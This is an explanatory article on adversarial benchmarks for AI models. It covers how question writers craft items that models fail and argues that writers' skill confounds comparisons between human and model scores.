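# How the skill of adversarial question writers confounds comparisons between humans and AI

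## How adversarial questions are written and collected

A benchmark is a set of questions with reference answers that researchers use to score artificial intelligence (AI) models. Most benchmarks contain questions that people wrote, or took from exams and other texts, without considering which ones a model would miss. An adversarial question is one that somebody wrote or kept because at least one AI model answers it wrongly, while people should be able to answer it correctly. Researchers usually report the results as a gap between a human score and a model score. The size of that gap depends on the models, but also on how skilled the question writers are and how well they know the target model's weaknesses.

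The target model is the model that a writer was trying to defeat, or whose failures decided which questions stayed in the set. A writer's fooling rate is the share of their submitted questions that the target model answers wrongly. The human baseline is the score of a stated group of people on the same questions. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field, sets this baseline at 100% and expresses model scores relative to it, so a model at 105% did 5% better than the people. The baseline depends heavily on which people are tested. *ARCH-B* (Parikh and García del Castillo y López, 2026), a test of matching photographs and drawings of the same building, reports a human baseline of 35%, when guessing would give 25%. Its participants were not experts, and a group of architects might have scored very differently.

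### Why researchers turned to adversarial writing

By the late 2010s, models were overtaking people on language tests soon after the tests came out. *Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of GLUE, a collection of language tasks that its creators had thought beyond the methods of the day. Models saturated it within a year, meaning that their scores became too high for the test to distinguish between them, and they soon topped the leaderboard of its harder successor, SuperGLUE. According to Stanford HAI, models now also match or exceed the human baseline on ImageNet (recognizing images) and MMLU (exam questions across many subjects), and tests meant to stay hard for years saturate in months.

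Some high scores came from shortcuts, which are patterns in the questions that give away the answer without the skill under test, so high scores did not settle what the models could do. The best-known evidence concerns natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. To build the SNLI data set, crowd workers read a sentence and wrote three new ones, one for each label. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) reports that the workers often wrote a contradiction by adding a negation, and a sentence that follows by replacing a word with a more general one, such as "dog" with "animal". A simple text classifier given only the new sentence picked the right label 67% of the time, against 34% for always guessing the most common label.

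Gururangan and colleagues then split the test into the examples that this classifier got right and those it got wrong, and ran three strong models on both parts. The best model scored 93% on the easy part and 73% on the hard part. The models had learned something beyond the shortcuts, but much less than their overall scores suggested. As one remedy, the researchers proposed having a system flag overused patterns as workers write, which is close to what adversarial writing became. Kiela and colleagues add that anyone who puts a model into a critical system needs to know its worst-case performance, while a test of typical examples measures its average performance.

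### Three ways of making an adversarial test

With a model in the loop, the writer sees the target model's answer to each draft and can revise until the model fails. Wallace, Rodriguez and colleagues gave trivia writers this kind of setup in *Trick Me If You Can* (2019), and the Dynabench platform later offered one in a web browser for several language tasks.

In adversarial filtering, researchers run one or more chosen models over a finished set of questions and remove those the models find easy, so no writer reacts to the model. *OfficeQA Pro* (2026), a test in which models must look up answers in a body of documents, first discarded the questions that models could answer from memory, which left 246. The researchers then ran the two strongest AI agents they had, set aside as easy every question that both answered correctly, and kept the other 133. Test makers can also filter the answer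 options. *HellaSwag* (2019) explains that for SWAG, a sentence-completion test, a language model produced candidate endings and the filter selected those that fooled a second model.

How many questions a filter removes depends on its rule. For ARCH-B, Parikh and García del Castillo y López generated 2,200 questions by program and ran four models on them. They kept the 1,013 questions that at most two of the models solved, and 354 remained after two researchers checked each one by hand. One of the four models, GPT-4.1, still scored 78% on the finished test. The best of the 25 models tested scored 84%, while the human participants scored 35%. Filtering by model failure therefore does not guarantee that people will outscore models, nor does it reliably remove shortcuts. Gururangan and colleagues point out that deleting all the contradictions that contain the word "no" leaves the word mostly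 in the other two classes, where it becomes a new clue to the answer.

Writers can also rely on what they know of models' weaknesses, without consulting a model while they write. *Towards Linguistically Generalizable NLP Systems* (Ettinger, Rao and colleagues, 2017) describes such a contest. Teams of "builders" made language systems, including some that judged whether a sentence from a film review was positive or negative. Teams of "breakers" looked at the systems' output on sample data, then took sentences from a supplied collection and altered each one slightly, hoping that a system would get one version right and the other wrong. A breaker might change "I love this movie!" to "I'm mad for this movie!", expecting a crude system to treat "mad" as a negative word. The breakers learned whether they were right only after the builders had run their systems on the completed pairs, so their success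 depended on how well they had predicted the systems' weaknesses.

### Trick Me If You Can

Much later work borrows from the study by Wallace and colleagues, which uses quizbowl, a team trivia game popular in American schools and universities. A quizbowl question is a paragraph of clues that all point to one answer, with obscure clues at the start and a giveaway at the end. A player who knows the answer "buzzes" to interrupt the person reading the question aloud.

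The writers came from the quizbowl community, knew a lot of trivia and had practice writing for tournaments. The organizers also offered prizes. In all, 115 people wrote 1,213 questions. They aimed 807 at an information retrieval system, which searches stored text for matching words, and 406 at a neural network trained on about 110,000 quizbowl questions. Writers could only use answers that had already come up several times in mainstream tournaments. The organizers wanted a wrong answer to reflect poor understanding of the question, not missing data, according to their page for the University of Maryland's *Human-Computer Question Answering Competition at UMD*.

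As the writer typed, the interface listed the system's five best guesses and marked where in the text the correct answer first ranked top. It also highlighted the words that contributed most to the guess. The writer tried to make the system fail, or at least to delay its correct answer. Writers who gave up could still submit their questions, so the set contains some that the target model could answer.

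In one example, the answer is Johannes Brahms. The first draft mentioned Karl Ferdinand Pohl, who showed Brahms the music behind the *Variations on a Theme by Haydn*, and the system answered correctly. The University of Maryland's *Seeing How Computers "Think" Helps Humans Stump Machines* describes how the interface highlighted Pohl's name. The writer replaced the name with Pohl's job, archivist of the Vienna Musikverein, and the system changed its answer to Chopin. When a later clue gave the piece's title in English, the system answered correctly again, but it failed once the writer put the title into German. In interviews, several writers told Wallace and colleagues that the interface helped most by exposing "stock" clues, which recur in old questions. Even experienced writers had not recognized some of them as stock.

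To test whether the adversarial questions were still fair to people, the researchers mixed 60 of them with 60 from a national high school championship and read them to intermediate and expert players. Players got 89.7% of the adversarial questions right and 84.2% of the ordinary ones, a difference that could easily be chance. They also buzzed earlier on the adversarial questions, with 42% of the text still unread, compared with 28% for the ordinary ones, a statistically significant difference. For these players, the adversarial questions were no harder, and perhaps a little easier. The test covered about one in twenty of the adversarial questions. Wallace and colleagues assumed that the rest were similar because they had gone through the same submission process.

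The questions were much harder for the machines. A third system, which no writer had seen, answered 54.1% of ordinary questions correctly but only 32.4% of those aimed at the retrieval system. Questions aimed at the retrieval system lowered every model's accuracy, but those aimed at the neural network had little effect on the retrieval system. This may be partly because unfamiliar clues led the neural network to wrong answers but mostly didn't change the retrieval system's results.

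One clue asks for a number that is "one hundred fifty more than the number of Spartans at Thermopylae", which is 450. The training questions included a clue about King Leonidas and his 300 Spartans, but the systems had no way to add 150 to that number. Matching words to past questions produced only the topic, so the guess was "Battle of Thermopylae". Arithmetic and logic of this sort were rare, appearing in 5% of a sample of 100 questions. Paraphrase was the most common technique (38%), followed by clues absent from the training data (26%) and multi-step reasoning (25%).

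In 2017 the best quizbowl system of the time beat a team of experts 475 to 200 on ordinary questions. In a later live match on forty questions written to fool the retrieval system, a human team of similar strength beat that same quizbowl system 300 to 30. At a larger live event in December 2018, seven human teams, from high school players to *Jeopardy!* champions, played several computer systems on more than 400 questions written to fool the neural network. The humans won every match.

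Those systems are long out of date. Sung, Mondal and Boyd-Graber (2024) note that large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots, are much harder for writers to defeat. Carroll (2026) reports in *Can AI and People Play Nice?* that the Maryland group's current system answered 70% of a recent set of quizbowl questions, while skilled humans answered about 55%. Computers are also catching up on adversarial questions.

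### Dynabench

Dynabench applied the model-in-the-loop method to tasks other than trivia. Facebook launched it in 2020 as an open web platform, and Meta AI's *Introducing Dynabench* (2020) presents it as a way to measure how easily people can fool AI systems. In each round, writers try to fool the target model, other people check the examples that succeeded, and researchers use the collected data to train a stronger model, which becomes the next round's target. The platform began with four tasks: natural language inference, question answering (starting from the data of an earlier project called Beat the AI), sentiment analysis and hate speech detection.

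The main statistic Kiela and colleagues report is the validated model error rate, which is the number of model errors confirmed by other people divided by the total number of examples written. It resembles a fooling rate for a whole pool of writers, with the faulty questions removed. The rates range from 33% for natural language inference to 44% for hate speech, but Kiela and colleagues warn against comparing tasks because the interfaces and target models differ. The writers also differed. Crowd workers wrote much of the material for the other tasks, but for hate speech the researchers hired analysts and gave them training and feedback. The task with the trained writers therefore had the highest error rate, but the figures don't show how much of that was due to the writers. In the later rounds of an earlier inference project, crowd workers had fooled the model less than one time in ten, and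 Kiela and colleagues predicted a much higher rate for expert linguists.

The engineering consortium MLCommons has since taken over development of the platform, which by then had more than 1,800 registered users and 500,000 examples.

### What the Maryland group now asks of writers

The University of Maryland group still runs quizbowl competitions under the name QANTA, and the 2026 edition added images to the questions. QANTA pays writers $5 for each accepted question, gives them an interface for testing drafts against computer systems, and forbids contact between writers and the teams that build those systems.

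QANTA's current guide for writers, *What's a Pyramidal Adversarial Question*, recommends paraphrasing facts rather than using their standard wording, and writing clues that take several steps of reasoning. It advises writers to crop, redraw or annotate famous pictures, since the originals may be in a model's training data, and to make both the text and the image necessary for the answer. An older QANTA guide, *How to Stump a Computer*, also suggests mathematics, common sense and material that crosses languages.

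Both guides spend as much effort on what writers must not do, because the easiest way to defeat a computer is to write a bad question. The older one describes a class in which students did stump the machines, but often with questions so vague that no human could answer them either. The current guide rules out five faults:

- several defensible answers
- unclear scope (a "where" question that a country or a city would satisfy equally well)
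- false assumptions
- subjective words such as "greatest"
- doubt about what type of thing the answer is

*How to Stump a Computer* takes examples from a German board game. One question asks the color of a flamingo's feathers, and the official answer is pink, although flamingos hatch white. Another asks for Columbus's "most famous" ship. The writer could instead have asked which ship's timbers were used to build a fort in Haiti.

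The guide's general test is whether a person with perfect knowledge could quickly confirm the answer. A question that identifies a television series only by its stars' earlier roles, one as an SS officer and the other as a spy, fails this test. Even someone who had watched everything would have to rule out many other actors. Naming specific scenes from the earlier roles makes the answer easy to check while keeping the question hard.

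QANTA questions should also order their clues from hard to easy. If the easiest clue comes first, everybody knows the answer immediately and the fastest to respond wins. If the hard clues come first, how early somebody answers shows how much they know. Rodriguez (2021), in *Evaluating Machine Intelligence with Question Answering*, makes the same point about comparing models. A single-clue question doesn't show which of two models is better when both get it right or both get it wrong, whereas a question with clues at many levels of difficulty will usually separate them. The format also tests whether a player or a system can tell when it knows enough to answer.

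"Hard" and "easy" here mean hard and easy for people. Wallace and colleagues found that the best system of the time did well on the first half of ordinary quizbowl questions, where the clues are too obscure for most people, because a computer can easily store the name of every aria in an opera. It lost that early advantage on the adversarial questions.

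## The argument that writers' skill distorts the comparison

A confound is a second influence on a measurement that nobody has separated from the one being studied. If one school sits an exam in a quiet hall and another sits it beside a building site, noise confounds any comparison between their pupils. Researchers use adversarial tests to compare the abilities of models and people, and the suspected confound is the skill of the question writers.

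In psychology, a test has construct validity if its scores are good evidence of the ability it is meant to measure. A confound weakens that evidence. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks and found that 53.4% offered some evidence of construct validity. They treat a benchmark's questions as a sample from a much larger set of possible questions, and point out that how the sample is chosen affects what the score means. For example, AIME, a mathematics exam that students take without a calculator, uses numbers that keep the arithmetic simple, so a model's score on it doesn't predict how well the model would handle larger numbers. Only 17.1% of the benchmarks took any of their questions at random from a defined range.

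The choice of question writers is part of a test's design, which can affect the results as much as the test's subject does. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the rankings. In some cases, benchmarks with the same answer format or task structure ranked the models more similarly than benchmarks on the same subject did. Rankings on one popular test of social bias were closer to those on reasoning tests than to those on other bias tests.

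### The argument in five steps

1. A score depends on which questions the test asks.
2. Adversarial questions are on the test because a model fails them.
3. How many failures a writer finds, and of what kind, depends on the writer's skill, effort and knowledge of the model.
4. Nobody has searched equally hard for questions that people fail.
5. So the gap between the human score and the model score partly measures the search.

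Some tests contain only questions that the target model got wrong. One example is the development and test sets of *Adversarial NLI* (2019), a large set of natural language inference questions, where people other than the writers confirmed the answers. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that hard questions need writers who can anticipate how capable models fail. Writers who lack this skill will find fewer failures in the same model.

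The argument implies that the gap between people and models on an adversarial test is weak evidence about which is more able, unless the reader also knows who searched for the failures and how hard they searched. Models may still be less able than people.

### Two writers and two models

Suppose a novice and an expert each write questions against an older model and a better one. The novice fools the older model with 20% of questions, and the expert fools it with 60%. Against the better model, the rates are 10% and 40%. All the questions are valid and the test keeps every one, so a model's score is 100% minus the fooling rate.

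| | Novice's questions | Expert's questions |
|---|---|---|
| Older model's score | 80% | 40% |
| Better model's score | 90% | 60% |

The better model scores higher when either writer tests both models. But if the novice tests the older model and the expert tests the better one a year later, the published scores fall from 80% to 60%, and models appear to have become worse.

The comparison between models and people is just as unstable. If people answer 90% of the questions correctly whoever wrote them, the better model matches their score on the novice's questions but falls 30 percentage points below it on the expert's, even though the model and the people are the same in both cases.

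Suppose the researchers keep only the questions that fooled their target. Every score in the table becomes 0%, and the models can be compared only by the number of attempts behind each set. To collect 100 successful questions, the novice must write about 500 against the older model and 1,000 against the better one. The expert needs about 167 and 250. But even these counts are misleading if a different writer targets each model. If the novice made 500 attempts against the older model and the expert made 250 against the better one, the older model would look twice as hard to fool.

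*What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (Bowman and Dahl, 2021) suggests occasional adversarial competitions that compare how hard it is to collect valid questions against each of several systems. This would recover the lost information if the same writers, or equally good ones, attack every system. A researcher can separate the writer's effect from the model's with all four numbers in the table, but not with only one number per model.

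### Every test has an author

One reply, which is partly right, is that all tests depend on who writes them, so adversarial tests are no worse than the rest. Bowman and Dahl argue that questions from crowd workers tend to be repetitive and easy, and often fail to isolate the skill under test. Ordinary crowd workers also produced the shortcuts in SNLI, which inflated models' scores. The gap between humans and AI on an ordinary test is therefore not a neutral baseline for correcting the gap on an adversarial one.

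Choosing questions because a particular model fails them ties the test to that model's errors, whereas an ordinary author's habits have no built-in connection to them. Bowman and Dahl note that this selection can remove whole skills from a test because the target model has already mastered them. A new model can also top the leaderboard by making different errors from the target model, even if it doesn't make fewer. Bowman and Dahl conclude that collecting model failures is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a useful benchmark.

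### A failure is real whoever found it

The hardest objection to dispute is that a valid question reveals a weakness in any model that fails it, however talented the writer. When a trivia writer's rewording led the computer to answer Chopin instead of Brahms, the computer was still wrong, and the writer's talent explains only how the weakness was found. A single good question is enough to establish that a weakness exists.

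A model's failure on an adversarial question doesn't establish how common the underlying weakness is. *BrainBench* (2026) tested eight models from two families, Claude and GPT, several times each on 100 commonsense questions, with a trap built into every question. Every model failed the same three questions on every run and answered the same ten others correctly on every run. The three failures are informative about those models, but the overall score is harder to interpret because it depends on how many of the writers' traps happened to work.

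A model's failure does not show that people would do better. *BrainBench* uses questions meant to be trivially easy for people, but lists the lack of a formal human baseline among its limitations. Only 32.4% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed included a comparison with people.

Bowman (2021) argues in *The Dangers of Underclaiming* that if a model makes any errors at all, someone can collect them into a test on which it scores 0%. Similar models will also do badly on that test, whatever their ability. A test can also be built this way against a person. Many questions about language call for judgment, so even a perfectly careful annotator will sometimes disagree with the majority answer, and would score 0% on a test made up of those disagreements. Bowman therefore calls absolute scores on adversarial test sets "meaningless as measures of model capabilities".

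That verdict fits sets containing only questions that the target model got wrong. It is too harsh for sets like the one from *Trick Me If You Can*, which also kept questions the model could answer. Scores on such sets partly reflect the model's ability, as well as the writers' skill.

### Worst case and average case

An engineer might answer that average performance is irrelevant. People who want to get abuse past a hate speech filter will look for its weaknesses and share whatever works. Kiela and colleagues defended adversarial testing partly on these grounds. For such a system, the expert's 60% is more useful than the novice's 20%, which makes the system look safer than it is.

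Treating adversarial scores as worst-case results answers much of the objection, but those results need careful wording. "An expert who can see the model's answers fools it with 60% of questions" states clearly what a certain kind of attacker can do. "The model scores 40%" leaves out the attacker and sounds like a claim about typical questions. A worst-case result also depends on the writer's skill as much as any other result does, because a weak writer may find few failures even when many exist.

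The expert's success is weak evidence of how a model performs in ordinary use. If a model errs on 1% of its users' questions, it gets 1,000 out of every 100,000 wrong, which is enough for a sizable test on which it scores 0%. A model that errs on half of its users' questions would also score 0% on a test of its own errors. Someone choosing a model for everyday work needs to know how often it errs, and these scores don't distinguish the two models.

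Interpreting the scores as worst-case performance can't support the claim that people are more capable than the model, either, because the question writers tried to defeat only the model. To compare worst cases, researchers would need questions written to defeat people too.

### Sensitive or biased?

Someone might also object that a skilled writer improves a test by making it more sensitive to differences between models. In the worked example, the expert's questions separate the two models by 20 points and the novice's by only 10. If every model scores 90% or more on a novice's questions, the test can barely rank them, and an expert is needed to find the remaining differences.

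For comparisons between models this is often right, as long as the same writers attack each model with equal effort and the same access to its answers. Even then, the choice of target can affect the ranking. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, used 18 models in turn to filter existing test sets. The models' ranking changed depending on which model did the filtering, and a model did especially badly on questions filtered by a version of itself.

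Extra sensitivity worsens the problem in comparisons with people because it applies to only one side. A doctor who gives one patient a full scan and asks another how they feel will probably find more wrong with the first patient. The scan is accurate, but the doctor can't use it to tell which patient is healthier.

Writers' skill and knowledge also affect which weaknesses they expose. Writers who know that computers struggle with arithmetic will write arithmetic questions, and writers who know literature will disguise quotations. Wallace and colleagues found that paraphrase was the most common technique in their sample, but they were counting what the writers chose to do. Paraphrase may have been the models' most common weakness, or just the technique that trivia writers found easiest.

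### Has anyone searched for human failures?

The weakest part of the argument may be the claim that nobody searched as hard for questions that people fail as for questions that computers fail. Examiners and quiz writers have spent a long time finding out what people don't know, and the obscure opening clues of ordinary quizbowl questions already favored computers over most players.

Examiners and quiz writers usually want to tell strong candidates from weak ones. They don't revise a question until everyone fails, and they don't check that a model gets it right. In adversarial tests, other people often check the answers, and the organizers discard questions that the checkers can't agree on. This removes many faulty questions, but it can also remove sound questions that people find hard. Removing those raises the human score, just as keeping questions that the model fails lowers the model score.

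Critics can also overestimate human ability. Buckner's *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) observes that skeptics examine machines' performance closely but rarely examine how the human standard was chosen and scored. Buckner calls the resulting bias "anthropofabulation", which means judging other creatures and machines against an inflated view of human ability.

### The contest in reverse

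The same contest could be run with the roles exchanged. Writers would revise each question until a panel of people failed it, and a question would count only if a model answered it correctly. The writers might ask the panel to multiply two six-digit numbers without pen and paper, or to recall a detail from page 212 of a report they had read once. They would also draw on common misconceptions. The best writers would be those who knew most about the limits of human memory and attention.

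If question writers built a test by looking for questions that people get wrong and a model gets right, the model would score close to 100% and people close to 0%. Most readers would attribute people's low scores to the writers' search for human weaknesses, not to an inability to reason. The same explanation could apply when a model scores poorly on a test whose writers looked for its weaknesses.

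The two contests differ in what a wrong answer shows. In many language tasks, the correct answer is whatever competent speakers take a sentence to mean, so people as a group can hardly be wrong. A model that misreads such sentences lacks something the test is supposed to measure, while a person who can't multiply six-digit numbers may still understand language well. This reply works only for questions that test the meaning of ordinary language. It is much weaker for trivia, where both people and computers can lack the relevant fact.

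A vision experiment comes close to the reversed contest. Ullman and colleagues (2016) cropped and blurred photographs step by step until most people could no longer recognize the object. At the last step, people's accuracy fell by an average of 0.71 on a scale from 0 to 1, while that of machine vision systems fell by only 0.14 on the same crops. Ullman and colleagues concluded that human vision relies on features critical for recognition that the machines lacked.

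Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2020), in *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines*, repeated the procedure with a neural network choosing the crops. The network's accuracy fell by 0.99 on its own crops. Another team had already found that people's accuracy drops only slightly on crops selected by machine. By the original reasoning, people must lack features critical for recognition, a conclusion Funke and colleagues call "obviously overreaching". Although nobody in these experiments was trying to defeat either side, choosing images to suit one side was enough to make humans and machines appear different in kind.

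Trivia has also moved some way toward a two-sided contest. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) describes two 2025 tournaments whose writers set out to challenge both people and AI systems, with rounds aimed at the known weaknesses of either. The AI systems beat the human players, who were experienced competitors, by more than 20 percentage points on 45% of the bonus questions and lost by that margin on 11%. On another 18%, both sides scored below 40%, and the rest were roughly even. In 2018, when writers from the same community aimed only at the machine, the human teams won every match. Models had improved enormously in the meantime, so the new instructions to writers explain only part of the reversal, perhaps a small part.

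Writers don't always succeed in making questions harder for models than for people. Sung, Gor and colleagues (2024), in *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?*, found that two supposedly adversarial question sets, Bamboogle and FM2, were easier for skilled models than for skilled people. If the models are good enough, searching only for questions that stump models won't keep people ahead.

### Performance and competence

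The argument so far depends on treating a model's failure on a valid question as evidence that the model lacks some ability. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, questions that step too. Competence is what a system knows or can do in principle, and performance is what it does when tested, a distinction that comes from the linguist Noam Chomsky. For example, someone who says "I swimmed yesterday" usually knows the past tense of "swim" and has made a slip.

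Psychologists rely on the distinction between competence and performance when they study infants. Babies drop their toys as if they didn't know that objects fall, but they stare longer at an object that floats without support than at one that rests on a surface. They seem to expect things to fall, and may drop toys because they can't yet control their hands. Firestone wants the same care in what the article calls "species-fair" comparisons of people and machines. Researchers can give machines human limits, give people machine limits, or choose different materials for each so that the task is equivalent. Firestone cites the study by Funke and colleagues as an example of the last approach.

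In one study that gave people a machine's limits, researchers showed them patterns of visual noise that a neural network had labeled as familiar objects, such as a crossword puzzle. The network could only pick from a fixed list of labels. When people also had to choose from such labels, they agreed with the network more often than chance would predict. The answer format partly explained an error that had looked bizarre.

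Some differences remain after such adjustments. Firestone gives the example of judging whether two simple shapes are the same. People learned one version of this task from about six examples, while the best of nine networks stayed near chance after a million. Firestone noted that nobody appeared to have tailored the images to people, and considered the gap deep. But Funke and colleagues trained a larger network on the same kind of task with 28,000 images, and it reached high accuracy. People still need far fewer examples, though they bring a lifetime of visual experience to the task.

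Equal scores can hide a real difference between people and models, just as an adversarial test can exaggerate one. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) asked people and models to state the rule behind their answers to abstract puzzles. When the models received the puzzles as text, the rule given with a correct answer was wrong or not the one the designers intended about 27% of the time for OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini and 19% for Claude, compared with about 7% for people.

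### Underclaiming

Misreading adversarial scores can lead to what Bowman calls "underclaiming", research writing that makes AI systems sound less capable than they are. In 2017, for example, Jia and Liang showed that a simple program could alter reading comprehension questions so that computers failed and people did not. The best system they tested scored 81 on the original questions, but 39 and 50 on two altered sets. By 2019, a newer system scored 69 and 77 on those sets, roughly halving the error, but papers went on citing the 2017 result as if it described current models.

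Other papers don't mention that a test was adversarial. Bowman found one that cited Adversarial NLI as evidence that language models "do not take into account the presence of negation in sentences". Adversarial NLI's test sets consist of questions that the target model got wrong, so they can show that models sometimes mishandle negation, but not that models generally ignore it.

Bowman expects it to backfire if researchers stress the limits of AI in the hope of discouraging careless use. A company that sees a system working well will stop listening to researchers who say it understands nothing, and may then ignore their warnings about real harms such as bias. Underclaiming also leaves society less prepared for more capable systems.

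Bowman proposes that anyone who reports a model's failure should state what kind of model failed, whether it is much weaker than the best available, and whether someone designed the test to trick that model or a similar one. These details would prevent most of the misreadings Bowman describes, but they would not be enough in the worked example, because someone could report all three without stating whether the novice or the expert wrote the questions.

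## Evidence that question writers differ in skill

The worked example used invented fooling rates for the novice and the expert. To measure how much real writers differ in skill, researchers have to test them against the same target model. Few studies do this, and the differences they report also reflect time, tools and luck.

Skill at writing adversarial questions has at least four components:

- writing clearly, so that a question has one right answer and informed people can find it
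- knowing the subject well enough to use more than the obvious facts
- knowing how models in general go wrong
- knowing how this particular model goes wrong, usually from watching it answer earlier drafts

A writer can have some of these without the others. The students whose questions neither computers nor humans could answer had found a weakness in the machines, but they wrote badly. Someone who knows only about models in general might ask for the title of a book that came out last week (Carroll's example), because it is too recent to be in a model's training data.

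### Several teams against one model

The closest thing to a controlled comparison is "Better Annotators", a contest held in May 2022 as part of a workshop on adversarial data collection. *The DADC Shared Task* (DADC Workshop, 2022) sets out the rules. Each team submitted 100 questions about short passages through the Dynabench platform, and the model had to answer by copying a stretch of text from the passage. The model did not change during the contest, and teams could practice against it beforehand without limit. They could not withdraw a question after submitting it, so failed attempts counted. An expert would then check the questions, and the team with the highest validated fooling rate would win.

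The rules banned questions that needed specialist knowledge from outside the passage. This limited the advantage of knowing the subject, so success in the contest depended mainly on knowledge of models, and of this model in particular.

The leading team, Kovatchev, Chatterjee and colleagues (2022), included linguists and computer scientists. Their report, *longhorns at DADC 2022*, recommends a systematic approach based on linguistics. They tested a list of tactics in pilot experiments before writing their official questions, and the model got 62% of those questions wrong.

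That figure predates the expert's check. The abstract in the *Proceedings of the First Workshop on Dynamic Adversarial Data Collection* (2022) describes the team's first place as "pending validation". The organizers planned to announce the results on July 14, 2022. The program on DADC Workshop's *The First Workshop on Dynamic Adversarial Data Collection* (2022) names three teams that presented their work, but neither it nor the proceedings gives a final validated ranking.

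A second team, three writers with postgraduate degrees in linguistics and language technology, kept more detailed records of their own questions. In *Collecting high-quality adversarial data for machine reading comprehension tasks*, Romero Diaz, Anioł and Culnan (2022) count 45 questions that fooled the model, 43 that did not, and 12 that the platform scored wrongly. In ten of those 12 cases, the platform marked the model's wrong answer as correct. In the other two, the writers had selected the wrong answer themselves, so the platform wrongly recorded that they had fooled the model.

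The platform marked the model's answer correct if its words overlapped enough with those in the writer's answer. One passage said that the film producer Eric Fellner was working on a sequel to *Tinker Tailor Soldier Spy*. The model answered with the title of the original film, and the platform marked it correct because most of the words matched. Romero (2022) reported this case and another to the organizers in *Task 1 false positives*, a thread on the workshop's forum. One organizer, Max Bartolo, agreed that the model had been wrong, told teams to flag similar cases, and offered to look into changing the threshold.

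These errors make it hard to tell how far apart the teams were. The second team fooled the model with 47 questions out of 100 by the platform's marking, 15 points below the winners, and with 55 by its own marking, only 7 points below. If two equally skilled teams each wrote 100 questions, chance alone would separate them by 7 points or more about a third of the time, and by 15 or more about one time in thirty. The contest is therefore weak evidence that the winners were better than the second team.

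The teams also worked from different passages. The platform assigned passages at random, but writers could skip any they disliked. Romero Diaz and colleagues skipped a passage when they agreed that writing even one successful question about it would be difficult, and they didn't record how many they skipped. A team's fooling rate therefore depends partly on how selective it was about passages.

### Learning to beat the model

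About half of the second team's questions came from sessions with a single writer, and the rest from group sessions. The fooling rates in the table exclude the 12 wrongly scored questions. Labor is the total working time of everyone in the session.

| Writers in the session | Fooled the model | Did not fool it | Fooling rate in successive sessions | Labor per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 21 | 22 | 0, 0.44, 0.50, 0.61 | 26 minutes |
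| Two | 19 | 13 | 0.57, 0.60, 0.58, 0.62 | 46 minutes |
| Three | 5 | 8 | 0.50, 0.33 | 74 minutes |

The rising rate in the single-writer sessions is consistent with the writers learning. The model didn't change, so the improvement must have come from the writers, the passages or chance. But each session produced only about a dozen questions, and the two-writer sessions show no clear trend. Romero Diaz and colleagues say the numbers are too small for strong conclusions.

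The team learned that the model was good at finding names and dates, even in a passage with several similar names. It did badly on questions that combined "what" and "why", or whose answers drew on separate parts of the passage. It also tended to give short answers, so the team began asking for the "full location" of a television plot, expecting the model to leave some of it out. A writer who had never watched this model answer questions might not have thought of that tactic.

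The three writers weren't good at predicting which questions would fool the model. Each rated every question from 0 to 3 for how likely it was to do so, and their ratings agreed only weakly to moderately. They had similar training and had practiced on the same model, but they still had different ideas of its weaknesses.

The team's results by topic suggest that knowing the subject also helps. Its questions fooled the model in all four attempts on science and five of seven on literature, but only eight of 23 on sports. The writers knew less about sports than about science, but the sports passages were also full of figures and lists, which they found harder to turn into good questions. The counts don't show which of these explains the lower success rate on sports.

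Writers sometimes sacrificed clarity for success. One of the team's questions begins "Despite knowledge of which fact does Buffy still allow herself to pass" and continues for another 17 words. Romero Diaz and colleagues concede that many of their successful questions were unnatural and unlikely to come up in real use. The contest's scoring gave them no reason to write more naturally, as long as a well-trained person could answer correctly.

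### Crowd workers and writing assistants

Differences are much larger when the writers are crowd workers. In *Models in the Loop*, Bartolo, Thrush and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned workers to twenty versions of the same writing task and collected 2,000 validated questions from each version. As in the contest, the questions were about short passages. When workers wrote ordinary questions, without being asked to fool the model, it got 0.63% of them wrong. Other workers saw the model's answers and earned a bonus each time they fooled it, and their validated fooling rate was 1.86%.

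Some workers also had a writing assistant, a second AI model that suggested questions they could accept, edit or ignore. The most effective assistants also suggested answers, and selected questions that the target model had already answered badly. With one of these, the fooling rate rose to 9.53%, about five times the rate without help. Because the researchers assigned workers at random and kept the target model the same, differences between the workers are unlikely to explain the increase.

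One group had this kind of assistant but could not see the target model's answers and earned no bonus for fooling it. The model still got 4.02% of their questions wrong, more than twice the rate for workers who were trying to fool it without an assistant. The assistant supplied knowledge of the model that the workers lacked. A fooling rate therefore depends on the writer's tools as well as the writer, and a report that describes only the writer is incomplete.

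The crowd workers and the contest teams probably faced the same model, since both studies describe it as the best question-answering model on Dynabench and trace it to the same earlier research. The second team's single-writer sessions had a fooling rate of 49%, about 26 times that of the unaided crowd workers.

Much of the contrast may come from effort. The crowd workers typically spent about a minute on each question, while the lone expert writers spent about 11. Bartolo and colleagues report that crowd workers without an assistant took about 81 minutes for each validated success, compared with 26 minutes for each success by the experts' own count. Measured by time, the experts were about three times as productive, not 26 times. With the best assistants, crowd workers needed 11 to 13 minutes per success, less than half the experts' time.

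These comparisons are rough because the passages differed, the experts could skip the ones they disliked, and nobody had validated the experts' successes. Crowd workers also might not have done better with more time. But the figures show how much the apparent gap between writers depends on whether researchers count successes per question or per hour.

### Trivia experts and students

A high fooling rate means little if the questions are bad, so writers' success also depends on how many of their questions pass editing. *How the Advent of Ubiquitous Large Language Models both Stymie and Turbocharge* (Sung, Mondal and Boyd-Graber, 2024) describes a two-round competition in which 12 teams wrote trivia questions. The writers were volunteers from the trivia community and college students. Their interface showed them several models' answers and the passages search systems had found, so they could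 see why a question had failed to fool a machine.

The teams wrote 399 questions, and the organizers used 184 of them after editing. In the sets written by trivia experts, 57% of the questions were acceptable, compared with 38% in the sets written by students. A typical rejected question asked about a film featuring one of the "most popular" icons in video games, but popularity here is a matter of opinion.

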